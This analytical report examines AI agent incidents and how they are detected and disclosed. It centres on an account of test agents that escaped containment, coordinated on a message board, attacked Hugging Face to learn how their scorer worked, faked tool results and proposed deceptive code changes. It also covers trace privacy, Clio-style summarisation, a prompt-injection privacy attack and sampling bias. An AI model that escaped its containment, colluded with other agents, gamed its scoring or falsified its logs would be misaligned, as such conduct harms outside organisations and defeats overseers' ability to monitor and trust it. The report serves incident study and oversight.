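The fullest public record is of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

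OpenAI's report lists several signs that came before the discovery:

| Date | Sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that used a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
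| 5 July | A shared software service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the runs and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

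*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers who ran the test. That's fair for the days of the attack, for which OpenAI reports no alarm. But OpenAI's tools had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and each time the staff treated the problem as a limited technical one. In a separate account, OpenAI explains that the staff didn't yet understand the wider implications of the message board. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know the board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. More alarms would not have helped much if that knowledge still didn't reach the people who could stop the tests.

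The discovery also depended partly on luck. The alarm on 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, and those attacks played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating the alarm, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might therefore have eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, but the two companies confirmed the link by comparing records.

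OpenAI has since extended a system in which models monitor agents' reasoning and actions. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI claims the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitor on a case whose outcome it already knew, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. Frequent false alerts could make staff less willing to pause a test.

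### Which traces the outside reviewers received

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI supplied the traces in stages:

| Visit | Traces | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | By searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | – |
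| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | By searching for every ExploitGym trace that mentioned the main message board |

The reviewers also received a copy of the message board, which let them test whether the traces were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the trace of the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found six of those 15 in the same traces, and its own larger check suggested the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After the third delivery, the reviewers located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and believe another six came from agents in the set.

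Without this test, the investigators might have taken 285 long traces for a nearly complete record. Others could use the same method whenever agents leave evidence in a second place, such as a database or a website, that the vendor did not use to choose the traces. The method estimates what is missing, but it can't find everything, since some agents also shared files elsewhere.

The fuller set changed the findings, and the reviewers learned much more from it about how organised the agents were than they had from the first visit. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was part of the name of two agents, one of which coordinated work by hundreds of others. The reviewers had assumed it referred to a stage of a project. They also learned that some agents had faked the results of their own tool calls. Their final count was about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which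 joined the attack.

### Reading 1,300 traces in six days

Many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the traces, label behaviour and pick out passages for a person to check. These agents often directed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of model time and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check closely.

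The reviewers openly describe errors in their analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behavior was.

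About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that its analysis was deliberately misleading, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had been. Checking the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

They also give no precision or recall for their labels. A search of all the traces found 96 with faked tool results, about 7%, but it missed a case they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. They say they are less confident here than about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. Findings based on direct counts, such as the number of agents and messages, deserve more trust than those about motives.

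### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, a model identified an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' traces in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60.

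The reviewers had no time to check those labels carefully, and many agents clearly had both motives. The difference still matters when choosing a fix, because hiding the answers more securely would do little about agents that already have them and want to pass them off as legitimate.

The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether agents tampered with the traces. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering with tool records that it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in the traces OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant other runs or other logs. The fakes the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but anyone who diagnoses failures from traces needs to know whether an agent can alter those traces.

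The reviewers could not settle this because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI had limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The remit also excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its handling of the investigation. The account of the missed signs in May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

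OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report, and the reviewers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their conclusions, but the wording is probably gentler than it might otherwise have been.

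Neither report lets outsiders repeat the analysis. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report has no code and omits the prompt the company gave the agents, whereas Hugging Face's postmortem of 29 July includes code and evidence from its systems. The reviewers had nearly the access on request that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have, but it covered only the traces, and OpenAI chose the dates and questions.

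### Failures found in old logs

After the intrusion, OpenAI had models reread the reasoning from millions of past training and test runs. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Reading single traces or tracking only the overall rate would not have revealed this rise. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its search, so these results don't show that it could have found the trend at the time.

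The review kept finding more cases. In July, CTech relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had found other agents that had escaped their intended containment. One source told Reuters that these incidents were limited and that none of the agents had left OpenAI's network. By late September, OpenAI was disclosing that agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. This happened without the company's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026).

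In June, an agent also got around access limits on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar cases, in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

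Outsiders found some of the activity on their own. Transluce discovered an unsuccessful attempt to attack a US Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also found misuse of other government sites but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A website's log can show what an agent did, but usually not whose agent it was, and only the vendor can match the activity to a run.

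Disclosures can rise without a rise in failures, because a company that searches more of its logs will find more failures. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may also reflect how much each company published, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR also found that many public accounts contain too little detail to judge how serious an incident was.

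### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports over 15,000 edits. Days after the findings were published, researchers reported that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

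OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks when the researchers published. The next day, it explained that it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of finding its own role. It said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications. It also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

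There is no standard, but the explanation is still a weak reason for silence, because incidents involving the same behaviour can affect different people. Readers of an earlier OpenAI publication could learn that agents sometimes use the internet in unintended ways, but not that agents had filled this particular wiki. The wiki's operators had an interest in knowing that, whether or not the behaviour was new to researchers.

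Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told the public. Even so, outsiders were able to document the case because of the wiki's edit history, and the public might still not know about it if the agents had written to a private database.

### The accounts compared

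The first table covers discovery. Times are measured from the start of the failure, or from the first breach for Hugging Face. A dash means the answer isn't clear from the public accounts discussed here.

| Case | First to notice | Until the vendor knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user | Days at most | Days at most, from the user |
| Anthropic's three bugs, August 2025 | Users | Weeks | Six weeks |
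| Claude Code's quality, spring 2026 | Users | Weeks | Weeks |
| Amazon's Kiro | – | – | Until the *Financial Times* reported it |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Nine days | Five days from Hugging Face, ten from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the German wiki, May 2026 | – | – | About 16 weeks, from researchers |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | – | – | About three months, from the prime minister |
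| Anthropic's breaches, from April 2026 | – | – | Three to four months |

The second covers the evidence:

| Case | Cause the vendor gave | Scale | Raw evidence released | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None in detail, but it separated the databases | One customer's database | The user's own posts | – |
| Anthropic's three bugs | Infrastructure faults | 16% of one model's requests at worst | – | – |
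| Claude Code's quality | Changes to the surrounding software | – | – | – |
| Amazon's Kiro | Wrong access permissions | One outage | – | Disputed by the *Financial Times* |
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them | 41 servers ran the agents' code; four private code repositories copied | A timeline, and 30 reasoning excerpts in the reviewers' study | METR and Redwood, for part of it |
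| German wiki | Misalignment, with no detailed cause | 15,000 to 17,000 edits | None from OpenAI; the wiki's edit history | Researchers made the findings |
| Medicare portal | – | One portal | – | – |
| Anthropic's breaches | Misconfigured tests | Three organisations | – | – |

The Hugging Face case is the only one in which people outside the vendor read many of the agents' traces. In several other cases, someone other than the vendor gave the first public account. That may be partly because these cases attract attention, while failures that a vendor notices and fixes quietly never appear in such a table.

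### How soon a vendor should publish

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July is a good argument for publishing early. It came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and four days later OpenAI's responders could connect the credentials they had found to a known intrusion. Early notice also lets other organisations search their records while those still exist. Australia had to investigate in September what an agent had done in June. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should require companies to make such incidents public.

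Vendors also have reasons to wait. Early accounts are often wrong, as the reviewers' three drafts show, and people may keep believing the first explanation made public. Describing a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. OpenAI reported one such flaw privately to the software's maker on 6 July, weeks before it published its report. Organisations affected by agents may also want to decide for themselves what to reveal. OpenAI gave this reason for withholding many names in September, according to Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale*, and added that some organisations might conclude that the agent had done nothing of concern.

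These reasons mostly apply to publishing causes, techniques and names. They are much weaker reasons not to publish a short notice that an agent has acted outside its limits, giving the dates, the kind of system it reached and what the vendor doesn't yet know. The vendor can correct such a notice later.

On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Each report will explain how the company discovered the behaviour, a detail that earlier disclosures often left out.

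ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's admission that it had previously often waited until it could publish several cases together. One of the six new reports describes an event from October 2025, and another covers 27 instances of a model rewriting its own working summaries. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

The main gap in OpenAI's new framework is that it sets no deadline for disclosing complex cases. These include cases that affect other organisations, where early notice is needed most. The Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that incident a day after finding the link, faster than the framework requires. The framework also lets the company decide whether to publish, and readers could not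 have learned from its first six reports what it had decided to leave out.

After a serious aviation accident, a public body independent of the airline and the manufacturer, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, leads the investigation and examines the flight recorders itself. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The investigation aims to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. METR and Redwood's reviewers, by contrast, worked at OpenAI's invitation, with data it supplied and dates it chose. State prosecutors can compel more disclosure, but their task is to enforce the law. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

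An independent investigator for AI agents could obtain traces that a vendor would rather not share, and could decide which weeks to examine. But it would first have to learn that something had happened. A plane crash is obvious, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a public wiki for months before outsiders documented them.

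## What privacy, consent and retention rules keep out of sight

A chat log mostly contains what one person chose to type, but an agent's trace also records the results of every file it opens and database it queries. These can include private files, passwords and customer records, some of them about people who have never used the product. An investigator who obtained a vendor's traces would obtain this data too, so contracts and privacy law limit who may read them, which also limits the failures anyone can find.

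### One trace before and after redaction

Suppose the shop's developer asks her agent to refund a customer named Nora O'Neill. The apostrophe in the surname breaks the agent's first database query. Its second query searches for "Neill" and returns two customers, Nora and Noah, and the agent refunds Noah. Before an outside analyst could read the trace, someone would have to remove a good deal of it:

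| Record | What to redact | What the analyst can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Nora's name | The apostrophe that broke the first query |
| A settings file | The key to the payment system | Whether the key was for live or test payments |
| The second query's result | Two names and addresses | That the agent chose the wrong person |
| A support note on the order | Nora's illness and her daughter's phone number | Why the refund was urgent |
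| The final report, "Refunded Noah O'Neill" | Noah's name | That the report and the request name different people |

If the same label replaces every name, the trace looks like a successful refund after one harmless error. Separate labels, such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2, would reveal the mistake but still hide the apostrophe. They would also let a reader collect everything about one person, which makes that person easier to identify.

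The developer accepted the vendor's terms, but Nora, Noah and the daughter did not. Limits on who may read a trace don't protect them from the agent itself, which can pass on whatever it has opened. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had sent 53 ChatGPT users' images to outside sites.

### How a public dataset redacts

Baumann and colleagues use two programs to redact SWE-chat before they release it. Microsoft's Presidio looks for personal details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog looks for credentials such as API keys and database addresses. They describe running Presidio on user prompts and the agent's responses, but don't mention running it on tool results, which are also in the dataset and are where the shop's customer records would appear.

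The dataset contains no images. In one of its sessions, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot because the feature was still broken. Readers can see the complaint but not the screenshot, so they may not be able to tell what was wrong.

Redaction doesn't make the developers anonymous either, because the dataset links sessions to public repositories and commits, which usually show who made them. This matters less than it would elsewhere because these developers chose to publish their logs, but other people whose details were in files the agent opened didn't get to choose.

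### Who may read what

Most traces never become public, and the vendor's terms determine what happens to them. The table shows the usual rules in late 2025 for Anthropic, OpenAI and the code editor Cursor. Companies revise these terms often, so the exact retention periods may have changed since.

| Account | Does the company train on the data? | How long does it keep the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer | If the user allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
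| Claude, business or API | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days for the API |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, API | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days |
| Cursor, privacy mode on | No | Model providers keep nothing |
| Cursor, privacy mode off | It may | It may store prompts and code |

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the vendor doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering the request. If an agent fails under such an agreement, the customer's own logs may be the only record of the failure.

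All these rules have exceptions for safety and the law. Anthropic's terms let it keep conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them as violating its policies. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that a small number of authorised Anthropic employees can read flagged conversations. A court can also override a deletion period. In 2025, because of a copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

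A 30-day retention limit can destroy the evidence of a slow failure. Some of the silent failures Wu documented lasted up to 60 days, and by then the vendor would have deleted the trace of the original fault. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could reread millions of old runs because they were its own training and test runs rather than customers' sessions.

### What the GDPR adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data regardless of what the vendor's terms allow. Three of its rules matter most for reading traces.

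Purpose limitation means an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A vendor that stores a trace to run its service therefore needs a legal basis before its staff can read it to study failures. Improving the same product may be compatible with the original purpose, and the law is more lenient towards scientific research with suitable safeguards, but neither gives vendors general permission to read traces. When a vendor handles data on a business customer's behalf, it must normally follow that customer's instructions, which is one reason vendors often leave business accounts out of their studies.

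Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. This is hard to do during open coding, because the reader doesn't yet know which details matter. For example, a reader can count failed refunds without customers' names, but needs the name to find out why a particular customer's refund failed.

The GDPR also gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances. If Nora asked the shop to delete her record, the shop would also have to deal with the copy in the vendor's trace. Vendors typically store traces by account and session rather than by the people mentioned in them, so finding her data could mean searching the text of every trace from the shop.

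None of these rules applies to data that is truly anonymous. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists three tests for anonymity from draft European guidelines: the data must not single out a person, be linkable to other information about them, or support a specific conclusion about them. A full agent trace would rarely pass, so vendors have turned to publishing summaries of many sessions.

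### Clio, step by step

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without having people read them. Tamkin and colleagues describe a pipeline in which each step removes some private detail:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It must leave out names and other private details. Each answer is called a facet.
2. Clio groups similar answers to the same question, using embeddings and k-means.
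3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any that still contain private information.

If the question were "What did the agent get wrong?", the answer for Nora's refund might be "refunded the wrong customer". That answer could go into a group titled "Acts on the wrong record", from which the vendor would learn what kind of mistake to look for but not that an apostrophe had caused it. Clio also treats facts about small organisations as private (the paper's example is a business with 15 people), so a failure that occurs only in one small company's software shouldn't appear in the results, even if it happens every day.

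In 2024 tests of how well it identified topics, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right category, and people judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups. But Anthropic now warns that nobody validated questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions in those tests, so the accuracy figures don't apply to questions about what an agent did wrong.

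When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they skip the minimum group size and the final check, and they can link results to accounts. This lets them find rare events that the company's published research can't show. In October 2024 they used Clio to look for unexpected risks when a Claude model first became able to operate a computer. But they are mainly looking for harm and rule-breaking by users, and an agent's mistake, such as refunding the wrong customer, might not count as either.

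### From chats to agent sessions

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and applied this kind of analysis to coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A model labelled each session by type of work and by how well it went. The researchers couldn't read the sessions to check the labels, so they compared the labels with telemetry. Telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code.

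Telemetry is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the conversation. But it can only test labels for behavior that leaves a countable trace. A count of changed lines can show that the agent edited code, but not that it ignored an instruction. Many of the study's examples come from public SWE-chat sessions.

In 2026 Anthropic also let three outside groups design their own studies. One of them, METR, studied how much time coding agents save and received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The conversations came only from consumer users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, which could bias the results. METR saw only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every group first. They altered or removed 1.8% of METR's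 groups, which held about 3% of the conversations.

Anthropic (2026) reports that badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare each answer with the conversation. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data. WildChat was especially poor practice data for METR because it contains chats rather than coding sessions, and SWE-chat would have been a closer match.

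If a question about failures asks what problem occurred and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, the model will find a problem in every session. Anthropic also warns that the instructions for naming groups favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to learn what each category contains.

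### The cost for rare failures

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones. This is because a group must contain a minimum number of sessions, m. If a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the expected number of failures reaches m only after m/p sessions.

Take an illustrative minimum of 1,000 sessions and a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The vendor would need 1,000 × 100,000, or 100 million, sessions. Even then the chance of reaching the minimum is only about one half, and a 95% chance takes roughly 105 million. The table compares this with the number of traces in which a perfect reader would have a 95% chance of finding a single case:

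| How often the failure occurs | To find one case by reading | To fill a group of 50 | To fill a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 million | 100 million |

These figures assume that the model detects every case and that k-means puts them all in one group. If it splits them evenly between two groups, the number of sessions needed doubles. The minimum number of accounts is another obstacle, because 1,000 failures at one company may count as only a few users.

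When a group of sessions is too small, Anthropic sometimes merges it with others, so a rare failure may be counted in a total but hidden under a vague title. In a sample of 250,000 sessions, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would appear only two or three times, and a reader of the summaries would probably never learn about it.

Asking a direct question, such as "Did the agent delete data without permission?", avoids the clustering, but the result must still meet the minimum. False alarms are a worse problem, as they are for any judge of a rare failure. At a specificity of 99.9%, the judge would flag about 250 clean sessions in those 250,000, along with the two or three real cases. If the minimum is 50, that total could be published, and it would make the failure look about a hundred times more common than it is. In an ordinary study, someone could discover the error by opening a few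 of the flagged traces.

### Can the summaries still reveal someone?

In 2026, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of its three outside studies. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases distinctive to that tool. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a breach of privacy, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. That would protect users better but make rare failures even harder to find, because a failure would have to occur in more sessions before it appeared in the results.

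Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tried a different attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with real ones from WildChat and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to repeat the private details. The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum group size, so the group is published only if the target's chat joins it. In the best case, the attack revealed the target's disease in 65% of trials, and its answers were almost never wrong. The model meant to catch private details missed major leaks.

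Imperial's audit can't rule this out, because its team worked from results Anthropic had already produced and couldn't plant chats beforehand. Anthropic considers planting chats possible but impractical, since an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates, and the chats would have to be picked in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues answer that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, might know the question and dates.

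Sampling is the stronger defence. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000 and the minimum is 50, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. The target's chat would still appear in only one study in 1,000. An attack on one chosen person is therefore very unlikely to work, but this protection depends on the sampling rate rather than on the models that remove private details. Agent traces may be easier to poison than chats because they include text from web pages and files, so an attacker might not need an account with the vendor.

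### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise to the results. In *URANIA* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues use it in a system they developed at Google. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method of this kind, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio.

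Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the summaries, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including any one conversation can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.04 the factor is about 1.04, so the probability of any published result is almost the same whether or not the conversation was in the data. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is much weaker.

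Urania starts like Clio, with a model summarising each conversation, but it adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that seem too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania counts these, adds noise again, and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model never sees the conversations, so an instruction planted in one can't make it repeat someone's medical history.

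This also removes most of what someone would need to diagnose a failure. Urania's list has about 200 keywords in the main versions, and a summary can hardly describe a failure for which the list has no words. Noise can also make an empty group seem large enough to keep. Urania then picks keywords at random, and the summary describes conversations that don't exist.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss on a public collection of chats, using the topics from a simplified copy of Clio as the standard. The totals for ε in this table add up the separate steps, including the one that builds the keyword list:

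| | Weakest privacy setting | Strongest privacy setting | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ε | 17 | 5 | No limit |
| Groups | About 3,700 | About 300 | – |
| Share of topics covered | 72.3% | 7.8% | 90.7% |

One step up from the weakest setting, coverage had already fallen by 36%, to 46.1%, although the number of groups had fallen by only 11%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which. When a model compared the two kinds of summary, the private ones won 62% to 70% of the time. This offers little reassurance, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the original conversations.

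Google has since applied Urania with a far stricter privacy limit, a total ε of at most 0.04. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. It reported on roughly 800 groups of conversations, excluding any group with fewer than 50. One of its measures was how often users discarded an image and repeated nearly the same prompt, a possible sign of failure. Differential privacy can therefore work for common behaviour in a large dataset, though this study covered image requests rather than long agent runs.

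Differential privacy makes rare failures hard to detect because it limits how much a few conversations can change a result. Ignoring δ, k conversations can make a result at most e^(kε) times as likely. With ε = 0.04, three conversations in which an agent deleted a database give a factor of about 1.13. If noise alone had a 1% chance of producing a warning about deleted databases, those three conversations could raise that chance to at most about 1.13%. With 100 such conversations the factor is about 55, and a warning could become likely.

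The same calculation gives frequent users less protection. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a person who discusses an illness in 100 conversations has much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee covering all of a person's conversations to future work. It would generally require more noise, and it would also hide a failure that one customer had encountered 100 times.

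## How sampling and reporting distort the picture

A failure can be missing from the data because of privacy rules, because nobody noticed or reported it, or because the report never reached the collection that a researcher studies. Some kinds of failure are much more likely to be missing than others, so the most common failure in a dataset may not be the most common one in actual use.

### From actual failures to recorded ones

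A simple model multiplies the number of failures by the chance of getting through each step:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the report enters the dataset

Suppose an agent breaks users' constraints 100 times in a month and gives a plausible but wrong result 400 times. Users notice 90% of the broken constraints, because they know what they forbade, but only 10% of the wrong results. They report 20% of what they notice, and every report enters the dataset.

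| | Broken constraints | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 400 |
| Cases that users notice | 90 | 40 |
| Cases in the dataset | 18 | 8 |

Wrong results are four times as common as broken constraints but appear less than half as often in the dataset. A team that knew the chances could correct for this by dividing the 8 recorded wrong results by 0.10 × 0.20, which gives 400. In practice it would have to guess, and the estimate depends heavily on the guess. Assuming that users notice 20% of wrong results gives an estimate of 200 cases, while assuming 5% gives 800.

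The number of reports can also change when the agent doesn't. If a new screen helps users notice 30% of the wrong results instead of 10%, reports of them will rise from 8 to 24. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix up how readily people report, how much they use AI systems, and how often those systems do harm per use.

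### Reading only the suspicious traces

A team that has all its agent's traces doesn't depend on user reports, but it can create a similar distortion when it chooses what to read. Suppose an automatic check flags 500 of 10,000 traces:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Share that failed | 60% | 4% | 6.8% |
| Failures | 300 | 380 | 680 |

Reading only the traces that the check flagged gives a failure rate of 60%. Pooling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces gives 64 failures in 200, or 32%. The true rate is 6.8%, and more than half of the failures are in unflagged traces.

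Sampling each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling, is sound, but pooling the results without weights is a mistake. Each flagged trace in the sample represents 5 traces, and each unflagged one represents 95. The 60 failures found among flagged traces and the 4 found among unflagged ones therefore give an estimate of 60 × 5 + 4 × 95 = 680 failures, or 6.8% of the 10,000 traces.

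The best way to divide the work depends on what the team wants to learn. The last column gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

| How the team spends 200 readings | Failures it can expect to find | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 64 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 200 at random from all traces | 14 | 1.8 percentage points |
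| 23 flagged, 177 unflagged | 21 | 1.5 percentage points |

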